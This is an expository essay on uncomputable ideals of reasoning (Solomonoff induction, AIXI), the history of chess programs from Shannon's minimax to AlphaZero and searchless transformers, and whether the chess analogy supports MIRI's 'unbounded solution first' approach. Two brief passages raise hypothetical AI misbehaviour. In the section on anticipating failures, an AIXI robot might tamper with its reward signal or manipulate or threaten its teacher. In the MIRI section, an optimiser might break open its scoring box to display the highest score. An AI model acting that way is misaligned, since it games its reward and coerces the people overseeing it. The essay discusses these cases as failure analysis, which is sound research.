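# Whether uncomputable ideals of reasoning can guide the design of artificial general intelligence

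## What is an ideal reasoner defined by Turing machines?

An ideal reasoner is a mathematically defined predictor or agent that is optimal by some standard if one ignores how much computation it needs. The two best known are Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, and AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on it in the late 1990s. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a stream of data by using every program that a computer could run. AIXI uses the same kind of prediction to choose actions that bring reward. No computer can carry out either procedure exactly, no matter how fast it is or how long it runs.

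Some researchers who study these ideals still hope they will help in building artificial general intelligence, a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) wrote that a key reason for the work was the hope that such models will "someday guide us towards powerful computable models". Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also admitted that the practical methods derived from the theory by then fell far short of it.

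### Programs and the uncomputable

Both ideals need an exact notion of a program, which Turing (1936) provided in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines its next move from its current state and the scanned symbol: print or erase a symbol, shift one square to the left or right, or go into another state. Turing's first example has four states and computes the sequence 010101… In the first state, the machine prints 0 and moves right. In the second, it moves right again, leaving a blank. In the third, it prints 1 and moves right. In the fourth, it moves right again and returns to the first state.

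Turing then treated the table of rules as data. In a standard code, the rules for printing 010101… become a 47-digit number, and every other machine's rules become a number too. Turing showed how to construct one machine that reads a coded description from its tape and prints whatever the described machine would print. This is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be equivalent to one. There are infinitely many universal machines, just as there can be any number of programming languages, and the length of the program for a given task depends on which machine is chosen.

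There are well-posed questions that no program can answer. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, from a machine's description, whether it will go on printing digits for ever. Running the machine doesn't settle the question either, because a machine that has printed nothing for a long time may print another digit at the next step. A quantity is uncomputable if no program can calculate it, however long the program runs. Faster computers, which help with slow calculations, therefore don't help with uncomputable ones.

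Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in this sense. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so even a very long string has low complexity if its pattern is simple. Legg gives the example of a one-line program in C that prints 1s without end. A program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for a string, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print the string. One can therefore find an upper bound on a string's complexity, for instance by compressing a file, but cannot generally confirm that no shorter program exists.

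The number also depends on the universal machine. Switching from one machine to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. Theorists often disregard the choice of machine for this reason. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more cautious, because for any given string one can choose two machines that assign it complexities as far apart as one likes.

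### Bayesian updating and the problem of the prior

Solomonoff induction is a form of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. When data arrive, one multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Legg gives the example of a coin that has two heads, two tails or one of each, with a prior of 1/3 for each possibility. The coin lands heads four times in a row. The probability of this is 1 for a two-headed coin, 1/16 for a fair coin and 0 for a two-tailed coin, so the updated probabilities are 16/17, 1/17 and 0. To predict the fifth toss, one averages the probability of heads under each hypothesis, weighted by the updated probabilities, which gives 33/34.

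The rule does not specify how to choose the priors. Equal priors work for three kinds of coin, but infinitely many hypotheses cannot have equal positive priors that add up to 1. Legg addresses this problem with two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that agrees with the data, so no hypothesis should have a prior of zero. William of Ockham advised against needless complication, so more complex hypotheses should have smaller priors. For example, most people expect 9 to follow 1, 3, 5, 7, although a more complex formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 33 next.

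### Solomonoff induction, step by step

The remaining problem was how to measure a hypothesis's complexity exactly. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed using the length of the input that a universal Turing machine needs to produce the data.

1. Fix a universal machine and list all of its programs.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, which equals the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. These starting weights are the universal prior.
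3. Strike out every program whose output contradicts the data seen so far.
4. Add up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1 next. The ratio of the two sums gives the odds for the next bit.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 9 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. (The lengths are invented, and in reality infinitely many longer programs would also fit.) The 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32 and predicts 0. The 9-bit program has a weight of 1/512 and predicts 1. The odds are 16 to 1 in favour of 0, a probability of about 94%. If the next bit is 1, the 5-bit program is permanently ruled out and the 9-bit program alone determines later predictions.

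In symbols, the prior probability that a sequence begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. The probability that a 1 follows x is then M(x1) / M(x). A technical condition on the machine, that no valid program forms the beginning of another, keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

The third step is the first that a computer cannot carry out. Some programs print part of the data and then keep running without printing more, and no general test can determine whether they will ever print the rest. Running more programs for longer raises the total for M(x) towards its true value. But the prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as they grow. Sterkenburg therefore classes Solomonoff's predictions as only limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses approach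 the right answer, but there is no way to know how close the current guess is or whether it improves on the last one.

Programs that each print one definite sequence can still be used to make predictions in a world with chance in it. An equivalent construction, which Solomonoff suggested and the mathematician Leonid Levin developed, averages over predictors that issue probabilities, such as "heads with a chance of 70%", and weights each by the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Legg reports that the priors from the two constructions agree to within a constant factor.

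### What the ideal guarantees

The argument for calling this predictor ideal depends on a theorem about log loss, which penalizes a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% whatever happens, 2 bits for a forecast that gave the actual outcome 25%, and zero for a correct forecast made with certainty.

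The theorem compares Solomonoff's predictor with any computable predictor. On every sequence, of any length, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds the other predictor's by at most a fixed amount, which is minus the logarithm of the other predictor's starting weight. If the other predictor takes a 100-bit program to specify, its weight is 2 to the minus 100, so the total excess is at most 100 bits, whether the data contain a thousand observations or a trillion. In the earlier example, if the data alternate forever, the 5-bit program makes no errors, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 5 bits over the whole infinite sequence.

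The proof, as Sterkenburg gives it, takes one line. The probability that the ideal predictor gives to a whole sequence is a sum with one term for each predictor in the mixture, and the rival's term is its starting weight times the probability that it gave to the sequence. A sum of positive terms is never smaller than any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the multiplication by the weight into the addition of a constant, and that constant is the bound. (Log losses add up in this way because the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply.)

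None of this requires the data to come from a computable source. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if they do, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities sum to at most about 0.35 times the source's complexity in bits, even over an infinite sequence. For a 100-bit source, the sum is at most about 35, so the errors must approach zero.

The bound is weaker for complicated rivals. If a rival's shortest program has a billion bits, the theorem allows the ideal predictor to lose a billion bits more than the rival. Forecasting 50% every time loses exactly 1 bit per observation, so it meets the same bound over the first billion observations. The theorem doesn't specify when the losses occur, and they may well come early, when data are scarce. The ideal predictor is also not itself a program. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 rules out any computable predictor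 that does well on all computable sequences.

### From prediction to action: AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor watches a sequence that it cannot influence. A chess player or a robot changes what it will see next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended the theory to such cases by joining it to sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. The agent's aim is the largest possible total reward over a lifetime of m cycles. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

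aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal machine and q is a program that stands for a possible environment: fed the agent's actions, it prints observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all the environment programs that reproduce the agent's history so far together with one imagined future, which makes it the universal prior again, with actions as an extra input. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the last. To its left, maximums alternate with sums, one pair for each cycle to come. The sums average over what the environment might return, and the maximums reflect that the agent will choose its best action each time. The argmax at the front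 picks the action with which the best plan begins.

A small example shows what this adds to prediction. Suppose two environment programs, again 5 and 9 bits long, fit the history, and the agent has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives nothing under the 5-bit program and 2 under the 9-bit program. With one cycle left, AIXI presses left, since the right button has an expected reward of only 2/17. With 100 cycles left, pressing left every time yields 100. Pressing right once and then using the better button yields 99 with probability 16/17 and 200 with probability 1/17, an average of about 105. AIXI therefore tries the right button first, as it would whenever more than 16 cycles remained. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, usually needs a separate method to balance exploring against collecting known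 rewards, whereas AIXI's formula already includes that balance.

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior. But this expectation is an average over all computable environments, and AIXI has no counterpart to the bound on a predictor's log loss. Legg gives two examples that show why. In the first, an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, with no way back. An agent that starts without information can only guess, and a wrong guess loses all future reward. In the second, only one of N buttons gives a reward. With about a million buttons, 20 bits are enough to identify the right one, and a predictor would incur only about 20 bits of log loss in learning which it is. An agent has to press buttons until it finds the right one, which takes half a million attempts on average if all are equally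 likely. The number of mistakes made in learning by acting can thus grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment, for AIXI and for any other general agent.

### Five meanings of guidance

An uncomputable ideal could guide the design of a real system in several ways, and may succeed in one but fail in another.

The most literal way to use an ideal is as a blueprint that engineers would turn into code and run. This is impossible for the exact ideals, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Only a version that limits the length and running time of programs could serve as a blueprint.

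An ideal could also be a target to approximate. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* compares Solomonoff induction to a cake recipe that requires counting out water one molecule at a time. No cook could do that, but a measuring cup is accurate enough for a good cake. Hutter similarly hopes that a top-down approach to AI can start from a general principle and derive workable approximations, as chess programmers did with minimax search (choosing a move by following every line of play and assuming that both sides play their best). The cake comparison holds only if systems closer to the ideal also perform better with a feasible amount of computation. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory helps tell good approximations from bad ones at that scale.

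An ideal could serve as a source of concepts without being approximated, because it would make a vague problem exact. A character in Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) argues that people who can write code to solve a problem on an infinitely powerful computer "have become less confused" about it, even if an efficient method is still far off. Hutter similarly offered AIXI in 2003 as a mathematical definition of the problem AI research is trying to solve.

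An uncomputable ideal can be used as a yardstick for systems that people designed by other means. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for methods of induction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind whose authors include Hutter and Legg, treats AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence, according to a measure derived from the same theory. The report compares the theory's present state to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to design a modern combustion engine. Engineers can still use thermodynamics to calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine, and a yardstick of that sort can be useful to people who don't yet know how to build the system.

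Last, an ideal can help researchers anticipate failures. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, living in society, and asks whether it would tamper with its own reward signal, or manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He thought tampering unlikely because it would lead to an early death and so to little reward in the long run. Because AIXI is defined exactly, others can check such answers mathematically before anyone builds a machine like it. If an agent with unlimited computing power has a fault, faster hardware will not fix it. Whether a real system has the same fault depends on whether it shares the feature that causes it, in this case the drive to maximise a reward signal that people control.

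## How did chess programs get from perfect play on paper to strong play in practice?

A program could play perfect chess simply by carrying minimax search to the end of every possible game. This is an unbounded solution, meaning a fully specified procedure that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. The mathematician Claude Shannon published it in 1950. Finding a bounded solution, which solves the problem well enough on a computer that can exist, took much longer. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People who hope that uncomputable ideals can guide AI often cite this history, so it matters which advances came from the unbounded solution and which came from elsewhere.

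### A value for every position

In 1913, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the idea that every chess position has a definite value, in what historians generally regard as the first formal theorem about games. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the original paper and found no argument that works backwards from the end of the game, although textbooks often credit Zermelo with one.

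Zermelo defined in purely mathematical terms what it means for White to have a winning position. There must be a set of continuations that all end in a win for White and that include a reply to every move Black could make. If no such set exists, White may still be able to put off defeat for ever, which counts as a draw. If White cannot do that either, Black can force a win.

Zermelo's version of chess had no stopping rule, so a game could go on forever. But the number of positions is finite, and Zermelo argued that a player who can force a win never needs more moves than there are positions. He reasoned that a longer win would have to repeat some position, and that the player could win sooner by playing the first time as they later did the second. This assumed that the opponent would also play the same way both times, a gap that the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár closed in the late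 1920s. The work did not help players choose moves, which was not Zermelo's aim.

### Shannon's compromise

Every chess position with a legal move has a best move, and *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure for finding one. Under the rules of chess, a game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Captures and pawn moves must eventually run out, so every game ends, after at most 6,350 moves by the count that Shannon cited, and the tree of all possible games is finite. A machine could label every final position as a win, a draw or a loss and then work backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the continuation that is best for the player to move. When it reached the starting position, it would have found a best first move.

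Shannon then showed why no machine would do this. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about 1,000 possibilities. Forty such pairs, the length of a typical game, give about 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need more than 10^106 years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but far too low.) A dictionary with the right move for every position would need about 10^43 entries.

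The practical alternative was to stop the search after a few moves and estimate which side is ahead. Shannon's example of an evaluation function, a formula for this estimate, gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts for 200 points, more than everything else combined. The score is White's total minus Black's. The machine then applies minimax to these scores as if they were the true values of the positions. This approach kept the method of combining scores from the ideal of full search but based the scores on the experience of chess players.

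Shannon used the name "type A" for programs that examine every move to a fixed depth, and he expected them to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per position. The fixed depth also causes blunders. If the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's, White seems to be a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture.

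A type B program follows forcing lines until the position is quiet and ignores moves that look pointless. Shannon took this idea from human players. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, one chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. But a program that ignores some moves loses the guarantee that comes with examining them all. Shannon warned that a crude filter would discard some of the strongest moves because they look bad at first, for example by leaving a piece open to capture.

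Early programmers mostly chose type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type A overtook it in the 1970s, when computers had become fast enough and programmers had better algorithms for exhaustive search. Most programs today are closer to type A but have some of type B's selectivity.

### Alpha-beta pruning

The most important of those algorithms was alpha-beta pruning, which skips part of the tree but gives the same result as a full minimax search to the same depth. Several people discovered it. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Alexander Reinefeld credit John McCarthy with noticing in 1956 that a program need not examine every branch. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used the idea in a chess program in 1958, and Alexander Brudno published the first paper on it in 1963.

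Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. (The scores below are invented, except that the value of each White move matches a diagram in Shannon's paper.)

1. The program examines all three replies to A and gets scores of +1, +4 and +6. Black would choose the reply that leads to +1, so A is worth +1.
2. The first reply to B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less after B, which makes B worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to. The program skips them.
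3. The first reply to C scores −6, so the program skips the other two replies here as well.

The program has found the best move with five evaluations instead of nine. The number depends on the order of the search. If the program had searched B first, then C, then A, and had always started with Black's weakest reply, it would have needed all nine.

In general, if every position has w moves and the search goes d half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one side), full minimax evaluates w^d end positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta evaluates

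w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding half of d up and down. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, by a common later estimate. At a depth of 4, full minimax needs 1,500,625 evaluations and alpha-beta needs as few as 2,449. The reason for the large saving is that one good reply is enough to refute a bad move. The program has to consider all the moves of one side but only one answer to each, so the tree branches fully at only every other level. The same amount of work can then reach about twice the depth.

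The programmer Arnold Griffith pointed out that the best possible ordering would require already knowing the best move in every position, which would make the search unnecessary. In practice, programs approximate this ordering by running a shallow search before a deeper one, or by trying captures first. These methods bring good programs within about 50% of the minimum number of positions.

Of all the advances in computer chess, alpha-beta depended most on the ideal of full search, because it is a mathematical result about minimax and nobody could have stated it without first defining minimax. But it did not make perfect play feasible. Even with the best move ordering, it would reduce Shannon's 10^120 lines only to about 2 × 10^60, which would take more than 10^46 years to search at one per microsecond. Programs still needed a good evaluation function.

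### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a series of chess machines that began in 1985 with ChipTest, which could evaluate 50,000 positions per second. ChipTest easily beat many other programs but could not have come close to beating a world champion. The magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* reports that speed later increased by a factor of 4,000. The 1997 machine had 480 special-purpose chips in a 30-node IBM supercomputer and searched an average of 200 million positions per second.

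With 35 moves per position, making a full minimax search 4,000 times faster deepens it by only two or three half-moves. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta, the gain is between four and five.

Deep Blue's designers listed chip speed as "secondary" in slides for the chip conference Hot Chips. They wanted the chip to include every evaluation term found in chess books, along with terms to correct every known weakness of computer players. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) wrote that speed was still important and estimated that an existing manufacturing process could make a chip more than ten times as fast. The team had judged a faster design too risky in the time left before the match.

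In an abstract that Cracraft (2005) posted under the title *DB Presentation (sorry about format)*, the Deep Blue team also attributed the victory to the large number of processors, a complex evaluation function and a strong emphasis on search extensions. Extensions make a program search further along certain lines, such as those with forced replies, much as Shannon had proposed for type B. Deep Blue was thus a minimax program that relied on engineering for its speed and largely on human chess knowledge to evaluate positions.

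Programs kept this basic design for the next two decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked in Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Besides alpha-beta, which never changes the result of a search, Stockfish used several shortcuts that can change it. One of them, null-move pruning, assumes that passing would be worse than playing the best move. If White would still be doing very well after a pass, the program doesn't search White's real moves in full. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse, so the program uses simple rules to avoid null-move pruning there. Such shortcuts let the program search deeper but make the search less faithful to full minimax.

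Stockfish could follow the ideal exactly in endings with few pieces. Programmers had used Shannon's backward calculation, which is feasible only for this small part of chess, to analyse all endings with up to six pieces and some with seven, starting from the final positions. They stored the results in a table that gives a perfect move for each position.

### AlphaZero

Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its evaluation function based on the results of its games, but he thought the known methods were impractical. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned its entire evaluation this way, starting with only the rules of chess.

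AlphaZero uses a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The program uses these outputs in Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a few promising lines instead of all of them:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of play. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good results so far, or have had few visits.
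2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result.
3. The program averages this estimate into the value of every position along the line, then starts another line.
4. After a set number of lines (800 per move in training), it chooses among the moves according to how often it visited them.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games against itself. Training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its expected results closer to how the games ended. The search usually finds better moves than the network would suggest alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the better network then makes the next search stronger. The rules already determine the value of every position, so the training supplied computation for estimating those values.

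AlphaZero trained for nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It searched 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe a longer match with three hours per side, which removed the objection that a short time limit had hurt Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six. It also outscored Stockfish when Stockfish had ten times as much thinking time, according to the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Stockfish did better only when it had 30 times as much.

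These figures show that a program can play better without covering more of the game tree. They do not show that AlphaZero needed a thousandth of the computing power, because the two programs ran on different hardware and AlphaZero spent far more computation on each position. AlphaZero moved away from the ideal by examining far fewer lines and by averaging the estimates below a position instead of taking the minimax value.

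### Engines in 2026

As *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) recounts, Stockfish's developers replaced its handcrafted evaluation formula with a small neural network and kept alpha-beta search. The network is quick to run because a move changes only a few squares, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. The network was trained on evaluations by an earlier version of Stockfish, which used human rules of thumb.

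Elo ratings compare programs that play in the same pool of opponents. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win. On 19 April 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Leela is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

Leela has nevertheless beaten Stockfish in recent tournaments. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, and adapted it to the way chess pieces move. This added more than 100 Elo points in test matches. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points from 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17. Versions of Leela with the new network beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout tournament and won two other events with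 about 40 entrants each.

The strongest programs therefore still search, but in different ways. Stockfish applies minimax to a huge number of quick estimates, while Leela averages a smaller number of slower ones. Both rely on evaluations that no person wrote, and neither the theory of perfect play nor Shannon's paper included a method for obtaining them.

### Chess without explicit search

If a network can learn enough from searches, a program might not need to search during the game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, producing 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network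 once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs there, its rating was only 2299. Memory cannot explain its strength, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The researchers also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search:

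| Program | Network picks the move directly | Network evaluates each move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | not tested | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | none | none | 2711 |

With search, AlphaZero and Leela each scored more than 400 points higher than the better of their two network-only versions. The transformer also scored about 400 points lower than the Stockfish setting that produced its training data.

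When several moves all seemed certain to win, the program had no plan to follow and sometimes switched between them until it was no longer winning. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. So even this program had some help from search during games. It had much more help from search in training, because producing the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on a single processor.

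By 2026, Monroe and colleagues had a stronger network of this kind. A version that runs the network once to pick a move scored 2374 on the same scale, 75 points above the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. A version that evaluates every legal move scored 2466. The training data again came from search, this time from games that Leela had played against itself.

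News reports and papers often say such networks play at grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because the evidence from human opponents comes almost entirely from fast online games and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time limits of classical chess. They also tried to improve Monroe's network by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. A network they trained on puzzles alone improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in play.

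A chess program described as playing "without search" may still look ahead inside its neural network, in a way that nobody programmed. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence from another study that a Leela network represents good moves several turns ahead while choosing the current one.

### When deeper search makes play worse

Depth-limited programs rest on the assumption that looking further ahead gives better moves. Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that in some games, a deeper minimax search with an imperfect evaluation function leads to worse decisions. This effect is called game-tree pathology.

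A simplified game shows how this happens. Every position is either won or lost for the player to move, and there are always two moves. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Suppose that wins and losses are scattered at random and that their proportions are the same at every depth, which requires about 62% of positions to be wins. Suppose also that the evaluation function misjudges one position in ten, again at random. The chance that the program misjudges its current position is then:

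| Half-moves searched | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

When the program looks one move ahead, its chance of misjudging a lost position rises from 10% to 19%, because it must judge both of the next positions correctly. Its chance of misjudging a won position falls to about 7%, because one mistake may not matter if the other move also wins, but this improvement is too small to make up for the extra errors in lost positions. A search that reached the end of the game would make no errors, since it would use actual results instead of estimates. In this game, then, a program gets worse as it moves towards that ideal.

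Chess mostly avoids the problem because its wins and losses are clustered. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be winning after any sensible move. In the simplified game, if both moves always lead to positions with the same value and half of all positions are wins, searching one half-move ahead leaves the chance of error at 10%, but searching two reduces it to 2.8%. The benefit is smaller in real chess because an evaluation function that is wrong about one position is often wrong about similar ones in the same way.

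Evaluations also tend to become more reliable further down the tree. A deeper search is more likely to find a checkmate, whose value is certain, or to reach an ending in the program's tables. As Shannon recommended, programs continue past unfinished exchanges before they evaluate, because a simple count of pieces is most misleading in the middle of an exchange.

Search improves chess play, with diminishing returns. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a single network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Those searches took an estimated five seconds or less per move on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, much less than the earlier ones.

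How a program combines its estimates can also affect how much their errors matter. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero benefited from averaging, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the current position. At the time, no alpha-beta program with a neural network could compete with the best programs that used handcrafted evaluation functions. Stockfish has since shown that minimax can work very well with a neural network if the network is fast enough.

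## Does the chess argument carry over to general intelligence?

In his 1950 paper, Shannon called computer chess "perhaps of no practical importance", but he hoped that a good solution would help people attack similar problems of greater significance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later drew a lesson from that paper. They argue that people who don't yet know how to build a general intelligence should first work out how they would do it with unlimited computing power.

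### Poe, Shannon and the argument

In the 1830s the showman Johann Mälzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that seemed to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in the Southern Literary Messenger of April 1836 that a person was hiding inside. He was right, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. In a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*, he compared the Turk with the calculating machine of the English inventor Charles Babbage. Poe reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. He thought chess had "no determinate progression", because no particular second move has to follow the first, and the opponent's free choices would interrupt any sequence the machine had begun.

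Shannon's search deals with both difficulties using steps as determinate as those of arithmetic. The machine can go through all the legal moves in a fixed order, so no single move has to follow from the position. It also works out an answer to every possible reply, so it doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do.

Yudkowsky tells this story in the dialogue on Solomonoff induction (which misdates Poe's essay to 1833). Soares tells it in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay of 2015. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

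1. Poe could not say how even an unlimited machine would play chess, and so was confused about what playing chess involves.
2. Shannon's search procedure removed the confusion in 1950, although a machine that could beat the world champion was still 47 years away.
3. Anyone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less.
4. Nobody can yet say how to do some of what a general intelligence should do, even with unlimited computing power.
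5. Researchers should therefore look for the unbounded solution first.

Soares supports the fourth step with an example. Suppose you had a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and wanted it to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI would not help, because it treats each possible environment as a black box that outputs observations and rewards. To count diamonds, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms inside its model of the world, and keep finding them even after it learned to describe matter as protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this.

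By contrast, Soares considered computer vision solved in principle. If a box displayed pictures with questions about them and scored the answers, an unlimited computer could try every program up to some length as a model of the box, keep those that fit its past behaviour, and give the answers they predict will score best. The box would have to be indestructible, since otherwise the best plan might be to break it open and make it show the highest score for ever.

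### Understanding a problem and solving it

The third step is true because any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so a bounded solution is already an unbounded solution to the same task. But this gives no reason to look for the unbounded solution first, since someone who stumbles on a program that works has found both solutions at once and may not understand either.

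The step fails if the unbounded solution has to meet a higher standard. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search is a bounded solution to playing chess well, but it would choose the same moves on an infinitely fast computer, so unlimited computing power would not make it play perfectly.

The argument therefore depends on what people learn from an unbounded solution. The weak claim is that having one shows that we understand the problem, and the strong claim is that having one helps us find a bounded solution. Yudkowsky's dialogue mostly defends the weak claim, and its characters agree that the practical solution may need new insights, or even "a conceptual revolution". Soares makes both claims. He thinks the purpose of an unbounded solution is to supply concepts and methods, as Shannon's paper supplied game trees and backtracking search, so nobody needs to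 run it.

The weak claim has some merit, because asking for an unbounded solution exposes empty terms. A theorist might define the ideal chess program as one that always picks the move with the greatest "goodness", G, without saying how to calculate G. Trying to write the program would reveal the gap at once. But since nobody can run an unbounded solution, a proof has to replace a test. One of Yudkowsky's characters distrusts people who say that their algorithm would be intelligent on a computer too large to build. This suspicion doesn't apply to Shannon's search or Solomonoff's predictor, because mathematicians can prove what each would achieve.

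Sorting a list shows that the weak claim can hold where the strong one fails. With unlimited computing power, a program could try every order until it found a sorted one. Anyone who can write that program knows exactly what a sorted list is. But 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, while merge sort, a standard method that sorts each half of the list and then merges them, needs at most 69 comparisons. Nobody would find merge sort by making the brute-force search a little less thorough, because merge sort uses a fact that the search ignores: if A belongs before B and B before C, there is no need to compare A with C.

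An unbounded solution can also be so general that writing it takes little understanding of the particular problem. Soares's program for the box would work equally well on pictures, conversation or chess, and it contains nothing about edges, grammar or checkmate. One could similarly "solve" chess by testing every chess program up to a huge length and keeping the most successful. This method uses no game tree, so it would not have helped the inventors of alpha-beta, which works by pruning one.

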